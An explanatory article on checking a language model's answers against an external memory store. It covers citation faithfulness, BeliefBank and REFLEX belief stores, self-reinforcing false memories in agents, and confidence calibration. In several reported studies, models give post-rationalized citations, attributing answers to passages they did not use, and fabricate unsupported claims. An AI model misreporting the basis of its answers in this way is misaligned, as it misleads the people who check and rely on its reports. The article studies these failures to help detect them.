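# Checking a language model's answer against an external memory: how to tell a stored belief from a fabrication

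## What checking an answer against an external memory involves

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has been given, called the prompt. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes and that don't change between conversations. Many systems add an external memory, a store of readable items outside the weights, usually short sentences or facts, and give the model some of these items when it answers. Anyone with access to the store can read it, which nobody can do with the weights. Searching the store for the relevant item therefore seems to be a simple way to find out whether an answer rests on something stored or whether the model made it up.

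In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) describe an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer 90 days to claim a bereavement fare after travelling. By their account, no such rule existed, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Checking the answer against the airline's written policy would have exposed the error. However, a model may reach an answer without using the stored item that matches it, and an answer can be sound even if the memory holds nothing to support it.

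### Weights and external memory

A model with an empty external memory will answer "What is the capital of Portugal?" correctly because the answer appears many times in its training text. If Ana is a private person, the answer to "Where does Ana live?" isn't in the model's weights, so the model can get it right only from an item in the external memory or by a lucky guess. Researchers call knowledge in the weights parametric and knowledge from the prompt contextual.

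No one can look a fact up in a model's weights, so researchers define its presence there by the model's behaviour. Under the definition Boer and colleagues adopt, a fact is stored in the weights if the model reproduces it consistently across paraphrases. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg, so one correct completion is weak evidence that the fact is stored.

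Boer and colleagues credit this definition to Fierro and colleagues, whose own version is much stricter. It requires that the fact be true, and that the model also believe everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. Fierro and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. By the stricter definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, although it states the fact when asked.

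The paraphrase definition is the workable one for checking answers, but the results depend heavily on how a tester applies it. Boer and colleagues put each fact to the model in three prompt formats and counted it as known if the model gave the right name in any of them. This lenient rule suited them because they wanted cases where the model could not have relied on its weights. Someone looking for fabrications would want a stricter rule, since a lenient one counts fabrications that happen to be right as knowledge. Consistent answers are evidence of where a claim came from, but not of its truth, because a model can repeat a popular falsehood under every phrasing.

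### How a memory item reaches the prompt

In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) describes memory as the ability to keep, organize and selectively recall information across interactions. For a single item, this involves five steps: the system writes the item, stores it, retrieves it when a relevant question comes in, and inserts it into the prompt, and then the model answers.

Writing to memory involves judgement about what to save and how to word it. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved items only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a newer system in which a background process goes through many past conversations and composes the memory from them, so the memory may contain sentences the user never typed.

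*From Storage to Experience*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes three forms of storage. A plain chronological record drops its oldest entries first. A vector store encodes entries as points in a high-dimensional space so that a program can search by similarity of meaning. A structured store holds entries in predefined relationships. The form affects the check mainly by determining what a person can read and what the search will find.

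Retrieval is selective. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product searches a user's history when context is likely to improve the answer, not for every response. The retrieved items go into the prompt as ordinary text, often with an index number that the answer can cite and sometimes with a confidence value, as in BeliefBank, which stores one for every belief. An item that isn't retrieved doesn't influence the answer, however well it matches. A person checking an answer therefore needs to know which items were in the model's prompt, not only which are in the store.

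Retrieval-augmented generation works the same way, but with passages from documents instead of remembered sentences. Most experiments on cited answers use passages, and the same logic applies to memory items.

### Four questions about one answer

Suppose that a system has inserted these three items into the prompt, each with a confidence value between 0 and 1:

- [1] Ana moved to Lisbon in 2024. (0.9)
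- [2] Ana may like jazz. (0.4)
- [3] Ana's sister is a nurse. (0.8)

The model answers and attaches an index to some of its claims. Checking the answer then means asking four things of each claim:

1. Does the cited index exist?
2. Does the item support the claim?
3. Did the model use the item?
4. Was the item itself well founded?

Each calls for a different kind of evidence. A few lines of code can confirm that an index exists. Deciding whether an item supports a claim means reading it and judging whether someone who accepts the item should accept the claim. The model used an item if removing or changing it would change the answer, so testing for use takes an experiment. Whether the item was well founded depends on its provenance, the record of where it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the relations in an AI agent's records in much the same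 way, and it ranks the agent's own citations as the weakest kind of record because they amount to self-reports.

A fabrication here means a specific claim with no basis in the external memory, the model's training, or sound inference from them. A fabrication can be true by luck, and a model that repeats an error from its training text is wrong but has not fabricated anything.

Four claims about Ana and Lisbon come out as follows.

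| Claim | Index exists? | Item supports claim? | Model used item? | Item well founded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana lives in Lisbon [1]" | Yes | Probably, with an inference | Very likely | Depends on provenance |
| "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" | None given | No item does | No sign of it | Does not arise |
| "Ana's dog is called Rex [2]" | Yes | No | Unclear | Doubtful, but beside the point |
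| "Ana's sister is a nurse in Lisbon [1][3]" | Yes, both | Only in part | Very likely, both | Depends on provenance |

The claim "Ana lives in Lisbon" is almost easy to check, but item [1] records a move rather than a residence. Inferring the residence from the move was safe in 2024 and becomes less safe every year. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives an example of the same error: a user mentions being in Singapore and wanting dinner there, and the system keeps recommending restaurants in Singapore after the trip ends. The stored sentence was true when the system wrote it. The item's 0.9 also applies only to the move. The weights presumably hold nothing about Ana, so the model must have either taken "Lisbon" from the item or guessed it. Changing "Lisbon" to "Porto" in the item and asking again would show which.

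"Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" has no counterpart in the store. A checker that treats everything missing from memory as made up would wrongly flag it, since the model will state this fact under any phrasing, even without the memory. If the model had written "[1]" after the claim, the index would be real, but the item and the claim would have only one word in common. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a similar case, in which a model that already has the answer "Berlin" in its weights cites a document about Berlin's night-life for the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany. They call this post-rationalization, meaning that the model produces the answer first and then selects a source to cite.

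The claim about Rex cites item [2], which exists but is about jazz. Wallat and colleagues remark that references to documents that do not exist are relatively easy to spot, and a program would have caught a citation to the nonexistent item [7]. Here someone has to read item [2] to find the error. The model could not have got the dog, let alone its name, from its weights or inferred it from a taste in music, so the claim is a fabrication. It would still be one if Ana did own a dog called Rex. The low confidence value of item [2] doesn't matter, because the item would not support the claim even at 1.0.

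The claim that Ana's sister is a nurse in Lisbon is harder to catch, because item [3] covers the sister and her job, and item [1] contains the city. But both items could be true while the sister works in Toronto. Multiplying their confidence values does not help, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 is only the chance that both items are true, if they are independent. Splitting the claim into "Ana's sister is a nurse" and "she works in Lisbon" shows that no item supports the second part. By the definition above, this claim is also a fabrication, although the model very likely used both items to produce it.

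These checks don't assess the quality of the stored items themselves. Ana may have told the system about the move, or the system may have inferred it from a question about flats in Lisbon, and the stored sentence would be the same either way. The number 0.9 doesn't help unless one knows who or what assigned it. HaluMem and MemGuard deal with memory items that a system itself invented, and a claim checked against such an item can pass on index, support and use and still be unfounded. The evidence of where an item came from may also be gone. OpenAI notes that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so an item can remain after the conversation that would have justified it has been deleted.

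### Support and cause

The standard terms for the difference between support and use come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a claim. The paper lists three versions of support, from strictest to loosest: the source contains the claim word for word, the claim validly paraphrases something in the source, or the claim follows from the source. "Ana lives in Lisbon" fails the two stricter versions and arguably passes the loosest. None of these versions depends on the model, so the same items would support the sentence if a different model or a person had written it.

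Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused a model's answer. Worledge and colleagues confined it to training data and defined it counterfactually, by what the model would have answered had it trained without a given source. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. A source contributed if leaving it out would change the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer would become "3,475,000 meters", which has the same content.

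*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the prompt. It removes parts of the text supplied to the model, mainly single sentences from documents such as Wikipedia articles and news stories, to see which ones caused the answer. We can treat memory items the same way, using the test of content from the moon example. An item *s* in the prompt's set of items *C* contributed to a claim if the model, given *C* − *s* (the same set without *s*), no longer produces an answer that implies the claim.

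A memory item can cause a statement without supporting it, and the reverse also happens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a fact in its prompt and writes something inaccurate. A search for support finds nothing, while a search for causes finds the misread item, which is needed to correct the error. An item may also state exactly what the model wrote but have had no effect on it. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on it. Their definition does not consider the document's quality. Wang and colleagues observe that work on attribution usually takes the source as given, and that a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing. Under the conditional definition of support used here, though, a false item can still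 support a claim, so whether the item itself is well founded is a separate question.

A citation is poor evidence of where an answer came from if a few copied words can move it to another passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, took four consecutive words from a claim, pasted them into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. The passage that the model had originally cited stayed in the prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. In one case, the model moved its citation for Heath Ledger playing the Joker from an article on Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

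Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether a model uses the passages it is given. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, typically a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that reported the false value had followed the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from its weights. Across six small open models, between 1.2% (6 of 498) and 15.7% (70 of 446) of the claims the test could classify came from the weights. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages.

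These rates can vary with the distance between the false date and the true one. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the dates were two to five years apart and 16.3% when they were more than a century apart, so the test partly measures how implausible the model finds the edit. A model that rejects an implausible date may still have relied on the passage when the date was right.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic checks of support did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the weights. Their explanation is that a model answering from its weights picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This is convincing for an ordinary prompt, where the passage and the weights contain the same value and reading the passage cannot show which one the model used. It is less convincing for their experiment, because the edited passages contradicted the claims. For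 one model, none of the 35 cited passages contained the value that the model asserted. A careful human reader would have noticed all 35 mismatches, so part of the failure seems to be that automatic checkers are bad at comparing dates.

A removal test can also mislead when a fact is in both the store and the model's weights. If Ana's store had a fourth item, "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal", and the model cited it, removing the item would not change the answer, because the model can produce the same answer from its weights. The test would suggest that the model did not use the item, yet the model may well have read the answer from the prompt. Boer and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the source of an answer from the model's internal activity, and it attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt when either source would have sufficed. In such cases, changing the item, as Abbas and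 colleagues do, is more informative than deleting it.

### When no item matches

A claim that matches no item in the memory may come from the model's weights, as the capital of Portugal would, or follow soundly from several items taken together. The part of the memory that users can read may also be incomplete, so failing to find an item there does not show that none exists. ChatGPT's memory summary does not necessarily include every detail the system can draw on, and OpenAI says the list of sources under a response "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

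One has to rule these out before concluding from "no item" that an answer is a fabrication. For the weights, the obvious method is the paraphrase test with the memory switched off, which here means asking for the name of Ana's dog in five different ways. If the model gives five different names or declines to answer, the weights held no such fact. If it answers Rex every time, the result is harder to interpret, because a model might give the same common name for any dog it has no information about. Asking about the dog of another, equally unknown person would help to distinguish a stored name from a default guess. If the model also calls that dog Rex, the consistency came from a default guess.

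## BeliefBank: a store that gives every belief a confidence

A model can answer a question the same way under every phrasing and still contradict itself when asked about a related fact. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, report a real exchange in which a model said that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue, then that plants produce oxygen, and finally that the gas plants produce is green. These answers don't show what colour the model took oxygen to be. *BeliefBank* adds an external memory that records the model's answers and corrects those that clash with the rest. The paper specifies every part of this memory exactly, which makes it a good case for working out how much evidence a match between an answer and a stored belief provides.

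### Beliefs, rules and consistency

In the BeliefBank paper, a system believes a sentence if its answers are consistent with that sentence. BeliefBank stores each belief as a triple (*s*, *l*, *w*), where *s* is a sentence, *l* is the label true or false, and *w* is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, as in ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The label "false" means that the system believes the opposite, so ("a poodle is a bird", false, 0.9) records the belief that a poodle is not a bird. The weight is the confidence that the model outputs with its yes or no answer, which may or may not be reliable.

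A constraint is a rule that links two sentences and carries a penalty. The rule "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", with weight 0.8, adds a penalty of 0.8 if the system believes that a poodle is a dog but not that a poodle has a tail. Saying that nothing is both a bird and a fish takes two rules, one from "bird" to "not fish" and one from "fish" to "not bird".

A rule is applicable when the system believes its condition, and violated when the system believes the condition but not the conclusion. Kassner and colleagues then define:

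consistency = 1 − (number of violated rules ÷ number of applicable rules)

Nothing in this formula refers to the world. A store that labels swallows as fish with gills, and not as birds, could score 100%.

### How the solver settles a contradiction

Suppose the model answers yes to "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and yes to "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.6, and each of the two exclusion rules has weight 1.0. Both rules apply and the answers violate both, so consistency is zero.

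BeliefBank hands the conflict to a solver, a program that searches for the assignment of true and false with the lowest total penalty. Computer scientists call this a weighted MaxSAT problem, short for maximum satisfiability. The solver treats each of the model's answers as one more constraint, with the model's confidence as the penalty for overruling it. That leaves four possible assignments:

| "A swallow is a bird" | "A swallow is a fish" | Total penalty |
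|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| False | True | 0.9 |
| True | False | 0.6 |
| False | False | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 |

The option with the lowest penalty is to keep "bird" as true and change "fish" to false. Only the rule from "bird" to "not fish" still applies, and the store satisfies it, so consistency is now 100%.

The outcome depends entirely on the weights. If the two exclusion rules had weights of 0.2, the penalty for violating both would be only 0.4, and the solver would keep the contradiction. If the model had been more confident about "fish" than about "bird", the solver would have dropped "bird", and consistency would still have reached 100%. Kassner and colleagues didn't retrain the model, but they tuned the rule weights on 1,072 labelled facts about seven entities, so the system depended on some labelled data.

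With more beliefs in the store, the solver can use more than the confidences of two conflicting beliefs. In the actual experiment, the model answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Giving up "plant" would have broken several other rules, because the model had also answered that a pine is a tree. Giving up "vertebrate" carried a smaller penalty and was correct.

### Putting stored beliefs back in the prompt

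BeliefBank's second mechanism, feedback, influences the model's later answers. Before asking a new question about an entity, the system adds three stored beliefs about it to the prompt. When asked whether swallows have gills, the model wrongly answered yes, but it answered no when the prompt included the stored belief that swallows are not fish.

Kassner and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the three beliefs. One picked them at random from the beliefs about the same entity. The other used the rules to find the beliefs that would clash most with a yes or no answer. For the question "Is a poodle an animal?", answering no would clash with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are strong candidates for the prompt.

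Surprisingly, the reminders help even though they contain only what the model itself produced. Kassner and colleagues say they can only speculate about why. A reminder may direct the model's attention to the relevant fact, or it may resolve an ambiguity. For example, "a swallow has wings" makes clear that the question is about the bird.

### The experiment and its answer key

The model was the T5-large version of Macaw, a question-answering system fine-tuned on about 400,000 question-answer pairs. It is small by current standards. Kassner and colleagues gave it 12,525 simple sentences about 85 animals and plants, in ten batches, and asked whether each was true. They took the 2,612 rules mainly from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Of these, 1,836 were implications and the other 776 formed 388 exclusion pairs.

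They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of sentences labelled true that are true) with recall (the share of true sentences that the system labels true). Most of the sentences were false, so a system that answered no to everything would have done well on a plain count of correct answers. After the tenth batch, the scores were:

| What the system used | F1 (%) | Consistency (%) |
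|---|---|---|
| The model's answers alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random reminders about the same entity | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant reminders | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the solver, and adding reminders to it raises F1 by less than one point. Random reminders raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency, so a system can become more accurate without becoming more consistent.

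Kassner and colleagues built the answer key in a way that favours the solver. People labelled only the sentences that did not follow from others, and the rules supplied the remaining labels. Kassner and colleagues call these labels "silver" because the rules hold only in general. The solver adjusts the model's answers to fit the same rules, which also moves them towards the answer key, so some of its 16.5-point gain in F1 may come from this overlap. This objection applies less to the gain from random reminders, because they are chosen without using the rules.

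Each part of the system also produced its own kind of error. The model alone labelled about 98% of the true sentences correctly, but only about 54% of the sentences it called true were true. For instance, it answered yes to "a poodle is a bathroom". The solver changed the model's correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because beliefs such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails" each counted weakly in favour of "cat" and together outweighed a strong rule against it. Feedback caused new errors when an early answer was wrong. With the stored belief "a poodle is not a mammal" in the prompt, the model switched from calling "a poodle is a dog" true to calling it false.

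### What finding a claim in the store establishes

Suppose the system outputs the claim that a poodle is a bathroom, and someone looks it up in the uncorrected store. The store contains the claim word for word, so the claim passes the strictest test of support. But it is there only because the model answered "yes" when queried about it, so the lookup compares the model's answer with a copy of that answer.

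Finding a claim in a store of this kind therefore shows that the system holds it, but not that the claim has any grounds outside the system. The match can be weak evidence that the claim is true, since nearly half of the sentences stored as true were false before correction. Storing a fabrication gives it no new basis, so an item the model wrote can be no better founded than the answer it came from. A missing item is no more informative, because it means only that nobody has asked BeliefBank about that sentence yet.

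A belief that survives the solver is somewhat better supported, because it has met a standard from outside the model, namely rules that people selected and filtered. However, these rules only connect beliefs to one another, so a false belief can survive if it fits the others. "A rat is a cat" came out of the solver for this reason.

The readable store is more useful for correcting beliefs than for confirming them. In a small trial, a person gave the system new information from outside by correcting all the wrong beliefs after the first batch, about six on average. The system then continued as before with the solver. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points, not counting the effect of the corrected beliefs themselves.

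These results date from 2021, and a current model is unlikely to mistake a poodle for a bathroom. But filling the store with the model's own answers is circular whatever the model's size, and many newer systems still do it.

### When a model keeps reading what it wrote

BeliefBank put each sentence to the model during a single pass through the questions. An agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, may return to the same topic repeatedly, each time reading its earlier conclusions and adding another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented a company and a figure for it, so that no model could know the figure from its weights. They started the store with ten records, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the model saw eight records drawn at random and answered a plain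 question about the company, and the program added the answer to the store.

Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with more than half of the store false, 39 recovered to less than about a third false, and eight ended in between. Chen and colleagues then added a gate that admitted new records only if they agreed with the majority. Every model's store ended up 99.3% false, because the gate admitted the falsehood and rejected the corrections. BeliefBank's solver has richer rules than this gate, but the rat example shows that it too can overrule a correct belief when enough other beliefs conflict with it.

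These figures depend on the random draw. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a similarity search, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell by 50 percentage points for stores that started 10% false, but hardly changed for those that started 90% false. Models also repeat a falsehood less often when they have already learned the fact. In tests with 36 real facts, models that saw only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best. A model won't have already learned a private fact such as Ana's address, so it lacks this protection.

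Deleting a bad item may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that draw general rules from their past tasks and store them. If an agent acts on a faulty rule, the record of that task contains the faulty actions, so the agent can infer the rule again from the record after the rule is deleted. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, an agent running on Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 20.0% of new tasks when it stored only raw records and in 7.2% when it also stored the rules it inferred. It reached 30.6% when it kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for a task where that seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. But stored rules are not always harmful. With Gemma-4-31B, storing both records and rules gave the best result on the same tasks, 56.3%.

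*Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives a simple example of a stored belief that did harm. Its agents build towers of blocks and keep notes in text files. One agent wrote that placing blocks does not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this advice, the agent's score for its tallest tower rose significantly. Before then, a search of the notes would have found exact support for the claim that blocks have to be thrown.

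### Belief graphs without hand-written rules

BeliefBank relied on people to supply its rules, which limited it to a narrow range of topics. Its successor, ConCoRD (2022), got its rules from a second model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models can still contradict themselves. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not.

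*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the model produces the rules as well as the beliefs. REFLEX turns each possible answer to a question into a statement and asks the model for premises that would imply it. It then asks whether the model believes each premise and accepts the inference, and repeats the procedure for the premises. The system also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The resulting belief graph, a network of statements and the rules that connect them, averages more than 350 nodes per question. A MaxSAT solver then removes the contradictions, as in BeliefBank.

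On EntailmentBank, a set of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 87.0% to 96.1%, but accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.9%. On two other sets, consistency rose by 7.7 and 10.9 points and accuracy changed by one point or less. BeliefBank's large gain in F1 may be due to its rules, which added human knowledge and were shared by its answer key, whereas REFLEX used only what the model already believed. The models and questions also differed, which could explain some of the contrast.

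One of REFLEX's errors shows how this happens. The model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas are water reservoirs that could always provide freshwater. But it strongly believed that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide freshwater, which together imply the statement. The solver therefore changed the model's correct rejection to acceptance. In a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, incorrect beliefs like these contributed to about 30% of the errors.

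REFLEX improves on a plain lookup in one respect. The solver's result determines the answer, so the beliefs and rules left in the graph are the actual reason the system as a whole gave it. Kassner and colleagues don't claim that the graph also explains what happens inside the language model. REFLEX builds a new graph for every question, so the graph is not a lasting memory. They left a persistent graph for future work.

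### Premises from outside the model

A solver can also check answers against material that the model did not write. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models a file of facts and rules, such as the constraints on a meeting schedule, and several related questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether the file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The system translated the answers into logic, and a solver tested whether they could all be true together with the file. If they could not, the system asked the model to revise as few answers as possible.

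With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets without contradictions rose from 0.56 to 0.94, and accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Taking the majority of 20 sampled answers to each question gave slightly higher accuracy, 0.86, but only 0.63 of the sets had no contradictions.

An answer that follows from such a file has support that did not come from the model. But the solver checks only for contradictions, and a claim can be consistent with every premise without following from any of them. For example, "Ana's sister is a nurse in Lisbon" contradicts nothing in Ana's store, so this kind of test would accept it.

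Some recent memory systems keep what they inferred separate from what they were told. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Hindsight, which has separate parts for facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries and opinions. Each opinion has a text, a confidence value and the time the agent formed it. Someone who finds a claim among the opinions at least knows that the agent inferred it. But a language model extracts the claims, and it can still store an inference as a fact.

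*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps rival conclusions in the store. After several failed calls to an online service, it can hold both "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests", each with its own confidence score. Seeing both gives the agent a reason to try again, whereas a single stored conclusion would have discouraged it from doing so.

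### Keeping track of what a belief rests on

If a conclusion rests on other items, the store should record which ones. Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s and 1980s, record the justification for each belief and withdraw the belief when its justification fails. Two systems from October 2026 apply this idea to agents' memories. *PACMI* (2026) relies on annotations for the links between items. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the justifications from dialogue while seeing only part of the store, so it could miss some or get them wrong.

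With links of this kind, withdrawing "Ana moved to Lisbon in 2024" would also withdraw a stored conclusion that Ana lives there, unless another item still supported it. A program can check for other support by following the remaining links. Language models often fail at this check, as Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found with ten open models in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In their simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority. When B also had the highest score, B was still the right choice, but the models chose B only 46.7% of the time. When another candidate had the highest score, they switched correctly 93.1% of the time.

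When the models wrote out brief reasoning first, the figure rose from 46.7% to 74.5%. In some of the remaining errors, the model treated the loss of priority as if it had removed B from the competition. So if a model changes its answer after someone retracts an item, that is weak evidence that the original answer had no other support, at least when the retraction is an instruction and the original text stays in the prompt.

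## Confidence values: what a number attached to a memory item can show

A high confidence value may let a person checking an answer trust a stored belief without tracing what it rests on. Whether it does depends on where the number came from. The 0.9 beside "Ana moved to Lisbon in 2024" could be any of five different kinds of measurement.

| Number | How a system gets it | What 0.8 would mean |
|---|---|---|
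| Answer probability | It reads off the probability the model gives to the text of its answer | The model gives this exact answer a probability of 0.8 |
| Agreement | It asks the same question many times | 24 of 30 answers were the same |
| Stated confidence | It asks the model for a percentage | The model wrote "80%" |
| Source reliability | It compares the source's past reports with the facts, or someone assigns a level | The source is right four times out of five |
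| Similarity | It measures how close the item is to the query in meaning | The texts are fairly close, but 0.8 isn't the chance of anything |

The weights in BeliefBank are answer probabilities, which are harder to interpret for longer answers. A model generates text in small pieces, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so long answers get low values. A model may also split its probability between "Lisbon" and "in Lisbon", so a low value for either one does not necessarily mean the model is uncertain about the city.

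Stated confidence is more text that the model writes, and it can differ from the answer probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A model's internal signals sometimes indicate uncertainty that its stated percentage doesn't reflect.

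### Calibration

Confidence values are calibrated if a fraction *p* of the claims given confidence *p* are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is a property of a whole set of answers. We therefore can't tell from a single item with confidence 0.9 whether the confidence values are calibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the claims into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

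ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a memory holds ten items marked 0.9 and ten marked 0.4. Seven of the first ten turn out to be true, and five of the second ten. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15.

Since 12 of the 20 items are true, marking every item 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the numbers would be useless for deciding which items to trust. The original numbers are slightly better for this. If we pick one true and one false item at random, the true one has the higher number 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Researchers call this measure AUROC, and guessing would score 50%. A checker needs both a low ECE and a high AUROC.

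Calculating either one also requires knowing which items are true. For Ana's memory, that means asking Ana.

On hard questions, a model's stated confidence can be far off. Scale AI, a data company, calculates a variant of ECE from the confidence that models state on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. In its February 2026 figures, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% right with an error of 46%. Newer models have replaced both, but developers rarely publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

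### How stated confidence responds to evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether a model's confidence changes appropriately with the evidence in its prompt. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions accompanied by various kinds of text and had the models state a confidence with each answer. For GPT-4o on 200 science questions, the averages were:

| Text in the prompt | Stated confidence | Share correct | ECE |
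|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% | 0.195 |
| Correct explanation | 0.986 | 91.5% | 0.073 |
| About half of the correct explanation | 0.948 | 82.0% | 0.128 |
| Correct explanation plus sentences that contradict it | 0.977 | 90.5% | 0.072 |
| Explanation belonging to another question | 0.861 | 70.0% | 0.171 |
| Explanation altered to conflict with the correct one | 0.875 | 67.5% | 0.200 |

Confidence mostly moved in the same direction as accuracy, but not far enough. Accuracy fell by 24 points between the best and worst conditions, while confidence never varied by more than 0.125. The model was overconfident in every row.

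A conflicting explanation raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence on school mathematics problems from 0.740 to 0.931, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Presumably the model followed the faulty explanation and was confident in the result.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models only partly follow Bayesian principles, under which evidence against a hypothesis should lower its probability. However, they recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. A model that switches from the right answer to a wrong one and reports high confidence in it may have updated properly on a false explanation. The mathematics result does show that high stated confidence can reflect a clear answer in the prompt, whether or not that answer is true.

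Both models also stated higher confidence when a passage appeared to come from a reputable source than when it appeared to come from an anonymous post. Every passage contained the correct answer, but the models were more accurate with the anonymous post.

Text can raise a model's confidence without containing an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two small open models a passage with the correct answer and added two passages that were on the topic but didn't answer the question. The models' average confidence rose and their calibration got worse. Similarity search tends to return such passages, so a high similarity score can accompany higher confidence without any additional support for the answer. When the two extra passages supported a wrong answer instead, confidence stayed about the same, although the models made more mistakes.

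### Thirty identical answers

Agreement across repeated samples doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe its own confidence. *Illusions of Confidence?*, a 2026 ACL paper by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, tested whether answers with full agreement hold up when other agents contradict them. The researchers chose 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then asked each question again after showing the model the same plausible but wrong answer attributed to several other AI agents. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after six agents gave that name.

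The size of the drop depends on the set-up. In a later experiment with the same model, when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, accuracy was 62% for facts that Xu and colleagues classed as weakly held and 81% for firmly held ones. A single peer with the right answer made a large difference.

To separate weakly from firmly held facts, the researchers also asked the model related questions. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If the share is 1.0 for the main question and 1.0 and 0.25 for two related questions, the score is 1.0 × √(1.0 × 0.25) = 0.5. This score predicts resistance to pressure better than agreement alone does, but it requires an answer key, which a memory about a private person doesn't have.

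The 30 answers all came from the same weights and prompt, so they show that the answer is stable under those conditions, but they aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence that it is correct.

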